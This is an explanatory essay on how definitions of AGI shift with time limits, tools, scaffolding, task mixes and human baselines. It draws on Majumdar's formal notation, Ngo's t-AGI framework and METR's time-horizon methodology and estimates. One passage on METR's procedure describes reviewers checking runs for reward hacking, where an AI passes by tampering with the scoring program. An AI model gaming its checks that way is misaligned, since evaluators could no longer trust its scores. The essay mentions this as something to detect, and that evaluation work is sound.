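# How time limits, tools and self-built scaffolding change what counts as AGI

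## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. The term became popular among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some of them thought their field had narrowed too far, to projects like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) recounts that researchers later dropped physical abilities from their definitions because robots kept failing at folding laundry and turning doorknobs. That left roughly the work a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

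In September 2026 prominent people in the industry began to say that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that Astra had a near-perfect score on its test of machine intelligence, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date years earlier, telling Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

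Very little of this dispute is about what Astra can do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, so no measurement could have proved either of them wrong. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, three other families did not, and the economic family was inconclusive because data on replaced labour were lacking. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but anyone can reproduce the pattern by hand once the terms are defined.

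### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model is the trained network alone. A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) adds that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. The software developer Simon Willison gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a task in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30.

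A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in an agreed format, other software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's input as text. That software is called the scaffold or harness. It also supplies the model's instructions, keeps its notes, calls it repeatedly and decides when to stop. Hugging Face prefers "scaffolding" for the instructions and "harness" for the loop, but acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is the useful one for questions about AGI.

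A model acting in a loop inside a scaffold is commonly called an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI's wording stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. Under either definition, a test of an agent evaluates the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic points out.

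Such tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A human baseline is people's result on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which Astra did so well, consists of small turn-based games whose goals and rules the player must work out without instructions. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, which is a higher bar than a typical player but a lower one than the best.

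### The blanks in a threshold

An AGI threshold is what a system must achieve to count as AGI under a given definition. Setting one requires specifying the tasks, the humans used for comparison, the success rate, the rule for combining scores, and the resources the system and the humans each get. Published definitions rarely specify all of these. For example, OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

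The choice of tasks can determine whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers core cognitive abilities and deliberately leaves out motor skills and specialised economic know-how. A system that prepares tax returns very well but cannot remember last week's client would do well by the charter's standard but badly by this one. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI separated narrow systems from general ones but, as Scientific American noted at the time, did not specify which tasks, or how many, make a system general.

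A definition of AGI also has to specify which humans the machine is compared with. One definition common in surveys of experts requires machines that can carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Read literally, that is a low bar for work such as drafting contracts, which a typical human has never done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes the phrase to mean typical practitioners, and contrasts this with a stricter standard on which the machine must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated individual as the standard.

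AI systems also give different answers on different runs, so a definition has to specify how often a system must succeed at a task. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each independent try. It then has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends the first measure where one working solution is enough, and the second where customers expect the same quality every time. The definition also has to specify how to combine scores on separate tasks into one verdict. If it uses the average, a system can make up for a weakness on one task by doing well on others, which it can't do if the verdict depends on its lowest score.

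Resources are what definitions of AGI most often leave out. A definition has to specify how long the human and the machine each have, how much computation the machine may use, and whether either may search the web or write programs. Richard Ngo's notion of t-AGI, for example, includes the human expert's time in the definition. A definition also has to specify who prepares the machine for the task and how thoroughly, because preparation can change a score substantially. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 98.6% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

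### Majumdar's formal version

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns these blanks into mathematics. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where the vertical bar means "given", and the symbols stand for the following:

- A is the agent, which he treats as any rule that takes the history of observations and actions so far and gives the probabilities of the next action.
- T is the family of tasks. Each task consists of an environment and a function that scores what happened in it.
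- μ (mu) is a probability distribution over T: how likely each task is to come up.
- Π (capital pi) is the measure of performance, normally the agent's expected score on a task when it keeps within its budget.
- B is that budget. It has five parts, which limit computation, memory, the number of samples or episodes, clock time, and calls to outside tools.

The expression is true when the agent satisfies nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for example, requires P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ for a task τ drawn at random according to μ. With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least nine-tenths of the tasks, weighted by how often they come up. The other axioms concern adaptation, transfer between tasks, combining skills, robustness, autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints. The list is debatable. The tool-use axiom requires tools to raise the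 average score by a fixed margin, so an agent that already gets nearly full marks without tools would fail it. But the definition would still need T, μ, Π and B if the axioms were different.

Majumdar holds that a claim of AGI without these indices is undefined rather than false. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on writing tasks and 0.3 on spatial puzzles, and the threshold for AGI is an average of 0.8. If nine tasks in ten are writing and the rest are puzzles, the average is 0.84 and the system passes. If half are puzzles, the average is 0.6 and it fails. Someone who says only that the system is AGI hasn't specified the mixture of tasks, so no measurement could refute the claim. The claim must also specify a computation budget, because scores generally change with the amount of computation allowed.

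This seems right, though "undefined" is a little strong. Speakers often let context supply an index, and Majumdar's corollary uses the milder phrase "semantically underdetermined". The distribution μ would also stop mattering for a system that met the threshold on every task in T, since its average would then meet the threshold under any μ. Majumdar sets that standard aside because a single badly chosen task would make any system fail. Current systems are nowhere near meeting it. AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark.

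A bigger gap, for anyone applying the formula to ordinary definitions, is that it does not include people. Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a criterion because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed the resources with which to measure them. But most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. Expressing such a definition in his terms means setting θ at the score of a chosen group of people. That score depends on the group's own budget, for which the notation has no symbol. B also has no entry for the weeks that engineers may spend preparing the system, so the formula does not separate that work from A.

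Majumdar also proves that no computer program can decide correctly, for every agent description, whether the agent satisfies the predicate. The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), according to which no algorithm can settle, for every program, a nontrivial question about what the program does. He infers that an AI system cannot certify its own generality by any such procedure. Researchers can still test a particular agent on, say, 200 tasks with a two-hour limit on each and count its successes. If the tasks are a random sample from a stated distribution and the agent succeeds on 180, its true success rate is very probably within about five percentage points of 90%. Majumdar accepts that such empirical progress remains meaningful.

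### One model, four verdicts

Suppose a laboratory tests one trained model on 100 office tasks, such as reconciling a set of accounts or planning a product launch. It compares the model with experienced professionals, each working alone. The model crosses the threshold if it completes more of the tasks than the typical professional does.

| Conditions | Model | Professional | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
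| One hour per task, the same office software for both, a minimal scaffold, one try | 70 | 55 | AGI |
| The same, with forty hours per task | 81 | 92 | Not AGI |
| Forty hours, after engineers have spent a month fitting the scaffold to these tasks | 94 | 92 | AGI |
| The same fitted scaffold, but a task counts only if three tries out of three succeed | 85 | 88 | Not AGI |

Each row changes one condition, and each change reverses the verdict. In an hour, the model wins on speed. In a working week, the professional wins by finishing long projects on which the model goes off track. The model wins again once engineers build scaffolding to prevent that. Repetition hurts the model more, because it fails different tasks each time, while the professional tends to fail the same few. Nobody retrained the model between these comparisons. Claims that it beat the professionals and that it lost to them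 could both be true, depending on the conditions.

### Model, system or organisation

The engineers' month of work in the example makes it unclear what has met the definition of AGI. A claim of AGI can be about the model alone, the model together with its scaffold, or a whole organisation of people and machines.

Testing even a claim about the model requires some scaffold, because a bare network cannot play a game or edit a file. Evaluators usually keep the scaffold minimal and identical for every model, and ARC Prize's standard version is designed this way. A claim about a system names a particular scaffold and includes its contribution to the result. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could run code and wrote its own map readers, search algorithms and planners for individual games. ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that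 the people it tested had no code interpreter.

The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* showed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game with OpenAI's own harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9%, the best result with the more helpful scaffold, with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) later corrected its own coverage, explaining that Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement, and this comparison does measure a difference between the models.

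An organisation can do more than any single system in it. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society concludes that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems achieve together. The people who choose the problems and build the scaffolds also contribute to such results.

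The human side of the comparison should match the machine side. *A Definition of AGI* measures a machine against one well-educated person rather than the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, which it sums up as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A company of a thousand people outperforms any one person, but that doesn't make its employees superhuman. Fried reports that Brockman spoke both of OpenAI having reached AGI and of the milestone perhaps being "about this model". If the proposed Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it is good evidence about the company but much weaker evidence about Astra.

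## Defining AGI by how long the human is given

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. He prefers this to a single yes-or-no line. Each value of t sets its own threshold, and he gives examples for six of them. Majumdar's notation, by contrast, has no symbol for how long the human gets.

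| Time for the human | Tasks on which the system must beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring an object in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
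| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo judged existing systems to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

The definition uses "most" twice, and one commenter read both as "more than half". On that reading, a system facing 100 experts on 100 tasks must beat at least 51 of them on at least 51 tasks, and it could fail the other 49 tasks completely. Ngo compares machines with experts because most people have little experience of tasks such as drafting contracts.

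A longer t sets a higher standard in two ways. It adds tasks that nobody could finish in less time, and it lets experts do better on the tasks already included, since a journalist writes a better article in a day than in an hour. Ngo expects systems to far surpass experts at shorter time limits before matching them at longer ones. He thinks the first system to match experts given 100 hours would be far better than any human at one-hour tasks.

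Ngo extends the definition to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. This is stricter than the wording for individuals, because "any" includes the best, so a (1 week, 1)-AGI would have to beat the world's leading expert at each task. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform everyone alive working together for a year. As a commenter objected, eight billion people can't practically collaborate on anything, so this is a way of picturing superintelligence rather than a test for it. The definition makes more sense for smaller groups, where it helps to consider t and n separately, because a hundred people working for a week supply about as much labour as one person working for two years but could not write the same novel.

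### The clock runs only for the human

Ngo's definition doesn't limit how long the machine may take or how many copies of it may run. In the earlier office-task example, the model and the professional each had an hour. Under Ngo's definition, the model could keep working after the professional had to stop.

He deliberately leaves out computation. He suggests that a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power the system needs. But he expects the hard part to be doing a task at all, and thinks a system that can do it would almost always need only a negligible fraction. The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also refer to human time and not to how long an AI runs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

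### Why a year might be enough

Some projects take people much longer than a year, yet Ngo says that a 1-year AGI would have to beat humans at basically everything. With the unstated steps filled in, his argument runs like this:

1. What makes long tasks hard for AI is mainly the need to stay coherent, which means keeping to a plan over time and correcting it when it goes wrong.
2. A system that can stay coherent for a year will therefore beat experts at nearly everything that takes them up to a year.
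3. Longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always divide into subtasks that someone can do without knowing the whole.
4. The system can also do the dividing and fit the results together.

The second step, from "most" tasks to "basically everything", works only if abilities rise together, because a 1-year AGI may by definition still lose on nearly half of all tasks.

Ngo gives several reasons to think coherence is hard. The longer a language model works, the further it strays from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks takes more computation, and each attempt takes longer, so developers gather less data. He adds that people still struggle with coherence even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. That last reason is weak. One commenter replied that people have had abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, which gave evolution little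 time to improve modern long-range planning.

### Are equally long tasks equally hard?

Early tests fitted the idea that a task's length is what makes it hard for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post cited results that the UK's AI Safety Institute published in May 2024, in which two leading models completed 20–40% of tasks that take people less than an hour and none that can take more than four hours. On the long tasks, the models made good initial plans but then did not test their work enough or failed to correct early mistakes, which looks like a lack of coherence.

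Task length is a much poorer guide when the tasks are of different kinds. METR (2026) found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. At that ratio, a system that could handle four-hour programming tasks would handle only tasks of about two and a half to six minutes in a graphical program. One cause is poor perception, which is unrelated to coherence.

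The length of task that AI systems can handle also varies within software. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that when results are easy to check and the work needs no new ideas, AI systems handle tasks about 20 times longer than METR's suite would suggest. On such tasks the AI can write tests, run them and keep repairing its program until they pass, so an early mistake does not ruin the later work. Length matters less when something outside the model catches its errors. However, no simple property seems able to replace length as a predictor. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, which had a model grade METR's tasks on a range of factors, concludes that simple, measurable properties do not describe the pattern of strengths well.

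The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes anticipated much of this in the comments in 2023. He wrote that a person takes about a month to summarise a 10,000-page book, and that AI might soon manage it. But it seemed to him that language models would never manage a month of original research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, without new algorithmic breakthroughs. So the kind of work done in the month matters a great deal. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect. He also thought summarising the book was harder than it looked, because an expert given a month would explore many connected ideas that a passable summary leaves out.

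Ngo guessed in the same discussion that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, the gap of 40 to 100 times in METR's figures amounts to a delay of about two and a half to three years. If visual skills improve as fast as the others, AI would become able to do equally long tasks years apart but not decades apart, which is roughly what Ngo said.

Success on a task is weaker evidence of wider ability in an AI system than in a person. Employers use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, and this works because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that AI systems can already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. Because Ngo's ladder sorts tasks by human time, readers may wrongly assume that a machine's abilities are correlated in the way a person's are.

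### Can long projects be split?

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives the fullest case for splitting up long projects in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything that came before it. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is awkward to divide. A month's work divides fairly well, and teams nearly always break up projects that take several person-years. She suspects that most big software projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks.

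Cotra doubts that splitting will work completely. She says that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the bigger picture might itself take two months. That isn't a problem for Ngo's view, because a 1-year AGI can do two-month tasks. But if planning always took a third as long as the project, planning a project longer than three years would take more than a year, so the system would have to split up the planning as well.

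Fermat's last theorem is a harder case than Ngo suggests. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles then spent about seven years on that part, mostly alone. Mathematicians can now divide his proof into short lemmas, but in 1986 nobody knew what those lemmas would be.

Steve Newman, one of the three people who built the first version of Google Docs, rejects the premise in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (2025). That version took about one person-year, and its makers could keep the whole system in their heads. He later founded Scalyr, whose software took dozens of engineers ten years and roughly 100 person-years. There he needed skills the small project had never taught him, such as reading through a month of failures and spotting the single change that would prevent a whole category of them.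 Engineers also learned about the system from every subtask. That learning disappears if a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory.

Two projects from one career are weak evidence, and people leave ten-year projects without the projects collapsing. Their successors learn from documents and colleagues. AI systems may be better at this than people. Greenblatt thinks they are already extremely good at picking up a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly. The disagreement is about how much of what a person learns in a year can be written down.

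A commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed measuring this by imagining an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on the project for only T hours and then leaves. The measure is the smallest T that would let them finish. The commenter thought a few days each might be enough to rewrite an existing program that comes with a full set of tests, even if one person would need a year. Greenblatt would cap the total labour at about 100 times the normal amount, to rule out absurd solutions. In these terms, Ngo's premise is that T is at most a year for almost every project, which seems plausible for software but much less certain for mathematics.

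The comparison with humans is also less clear for tasks this long, because people rarely work for a year without colleagues or a manager. METR acknowledges that a three-year time horizon could mean doing a three-year project with ordinary feedback or doing it entirely alone, and that its tasks can't be used to tell which. Ngo's definition doesn't specify this either.

### Expertise that takes months or years

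Byrnes's main objection is that experts rely on knowledge they built up before the clock starts. In one second, the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory that no AI of 2023 could answer at all, because he had spent years building up intuitions. Byrnes himself once spent a month or two working out the design principles of an unusual kind of lidar. By the end, if someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences and possible remedies, even if the question had never come up before. He suggested that the definition might have to restrict the human to knowledge that appears several times on the internet.

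Ngo replied that a month of lidar research is a one-month task, so his framework already assigns it to 1-month AGI. He argued that it would be unfair to ask only the questions that one expert has just spent months studying, and that GPT-4 would know plenty about lidar in general that the expert did not. Byrnes answered that Witten could choose the question himself, since deciding what is worth exploring is an important human ability. Ngo said that an AI could equally pose questions that no human could answer in a second. Byrnes called this cheating, because more time would not help GPT-4 with Witten's question. For Ngo, the purpose of the framework was to compare unlimited machine time with limited human time.

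Much of this disagreement is about when to start timing the human. Byrnes's answer takes a second if timing starts with the question about the laser, but two months if it starts with the project. Ngo counts the project, but he can't count the expert's whole education, or nobody would qualify as an expert on a one-hour task. A usable version of t-AGI needs a rule for when preparation ends and the task begins.

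Another commenter objected that learning a profession takes longer than a year. An AI that could do every existing job but could not learn a new one would still leave work for people. Dividing the training among several learners doesn't help, because if four students each attend a quarter of medical school, none of them becomes a doctor. Ngo's framework partly answers the objection, since a 1-month AGI must be able to become proficient in new fields, but that falls short of the mastery people reach after ten years. He could meet the objection by adding a 10-year category, but he would then have to give up his claim that one year is enough.

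Both objections rest on a technical question about how models learn. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while whatever it picks up during a task normally goes into its context, the text it is working from. Byrnes argued that weights can hold kinds of understanding that context cannot; for example, no amount of context would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field still largely treats continual learning as managing context. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes leaves open whether a model that keeps updating its weights could work, but says the learning would then come from the updating program, not from imitating people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes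 him as saying there is some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems".

Byrnes's stronger claim, that language models could never do such research, has held up less well. He compared it to building new fields of mathematics, and OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI can now do at least some mathematics that experts could not finish in a month. But a proof has a definite target, which the design of a new instrument lacks. Defenders of Byrnes could also argue that training methods developed since 2023 are the breakthrough he thought necessary.

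### The forecasts of 2023

Ngo guessed that the time over which AI could stay coherent would grow tenfold every year and a half, though he called this very rough. Starting from one second, and taking a day to be about 10,000 seconds, he concluded that coherence over several days was six or seven years away. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He compared the two views in a table, using his own estimate of what Ngo's would imply.

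| Year | Ngo's view, as Kokotajlo estimated it (seconds) | Kokotajlo (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinite |

Kokotajlo had two reasons. He thought that systems that had mastered roughly half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to generalise to much longer ones, and that they would also automate much of AI research, speeding up further progress. He noted that the two forecasts would hardly diverge until it was too late to act on the difference.

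The starting point matters as much as the rate. At Ngo's pace, getting from one second to one hour takes more than five years, which does not fit his statement that 1-hour AGI was a couple of years off. Getting there from one minute takes about two years and eight months, which is close to his estimate.

Nobody has measured t, because that would require experts and machines to compete across most cognitive tasks. The nearest substitute is METR's time horizons on software tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) reports that these horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. A tenfold rise would take 20 months at the first rate and 15 at the second, compared with Ngo's forecast of 18. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow. So Ngo was close on the rate,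 and Kokotajlo was right that it would increase. The best measured horizon at the end of 2025 was nearly five hours, far above either forecast in the table. But that figure is for success half the time on software tasks, whereas Kokotajlo's numbers were for systems that can do nearly all intellectual tasks of that length.

Ngo also predicted that, more likely than not, AI would be able to design, write and distribute whole apps by the end of 2025, though not the most complex ones. Cotra reports a five-hour time horizon for the leading model at that time, which suggests that Ngo was about right for simple apps. He also expected neural networks to have proved at least one new theorem by then, while the best humans stayed ahead on scientific breakthroughs. Both parts of that prediction fit the record of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which had found improved algorithms for matrix multiplication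 that Newman describes as incremental advances. Ngo was also right that people would still be better at typical manual work. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

His most clearly wrong prediction was that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. In *Where's my ten minute AGI* (May 2025), Ho asked why so little work had been automated if AI could really do hour-long tasks. Weak vision alone made the prediction false, because "any computer task" includes tasks that require finding the right button on a screen. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Jessica Taylor reviewed in *2025 in AI predictions* also overestimated progress, although she notes that people who make such forecasts tend to expect rapid progress.

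## Measuring task length in human time

METR's time horizon is the nearest substitute for a measured t. It is how long people take to do the tasks that METR predicts a model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human times. Choices at each step affect what the result means.

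### Timing the people

The set that METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the solution, and a program that scores it.

A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

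METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits a method that measures task length in doublings.

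METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate. Estimates are most common for long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Running the AI and fitting the curve

METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them where necessary. In reward hacking, an AI gets a passing score without doing the intended work, for example by tampering with the scoring program.

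This produces a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. METR fits a logistic curve to it:

log-odds of success = α − β · log2(human time)

If p is the chance of success, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. log2(human time) rises by one whenever the task length doubles, so the log-odds fall by β with each doubling. A more capable AI has a higher α for the same β. The fit gives related tasks less weight, so nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

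The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the human time at which the log-odds of success are zero. Suppose β is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is four hours, or 240 minutes. Then α is 0.7 × log2(240), or about 5.5. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than a four-hour task, so its log-odds are 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, a success rate of about 80%.

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.8 | 94% |
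| 1 hour | 1.4 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −1.4 | 20% |
| 64 hours | −2.8 | 6% |

This AI therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes if the curve still held for tasks that short. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

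An AI with a 50% success rate at a given task length can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose time horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and succeeded at the fitted rates.

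Extra tries therefore help less than they would if the AI had an even chance on every task. In that case, three tries would raise the share of tasks it solved at least once from 50% to 88%. But if it has no chance of solving a third of the tasks, no number of tries can raise that share above 67%.

### How much errors in the human times matter

METR's fit treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, drops that assumption. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the times of those who finished suggest. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A four-hour horizon could then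 be anything from about 1 hour 45 minutes to just over nine hours.

The estimated growth rate is much more reliable than the horizon lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that overstates all the human times by the same factor lengthens every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time.

An error that is larger for some tasks than for others could change the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its human times for those tasks would be too short, and it would underestimate the newest models' horizons relative to those of older models. Real growth would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

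### The estimates up to May 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The original paper (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR used the results to explain why models that beat people on many benchmarks were still not much help with everyday work. The best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on those that take up to a few minutes.

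In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which had only a small effect on the results, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
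| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although nobody had retrained these models, GPT-5 gained more than an hour, mainly because the mix of tasks had changed (a change in μ in Majumdar's notation). The doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says that revising the set showed how important it is to define that distribution.

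The larger set still had too few long tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by 2026 the best models were failing very few. Suppose a model solves half of the 31 long tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. With β at 0.7, that alone makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

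Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In a research note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) observes that none of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks matters more than any choice about how to analyse them.

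On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The tasks could show that a model's horizon was around 16 hours or longer, but not how much longer.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

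Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

These figures are rounded, but they fit the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours in November 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would give about 32 hours by early September 2026, when Astra came out. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If a working week is 40 hours, the best models reached the top of her range months before the end of the year, although on different tasks from those she had in mind.

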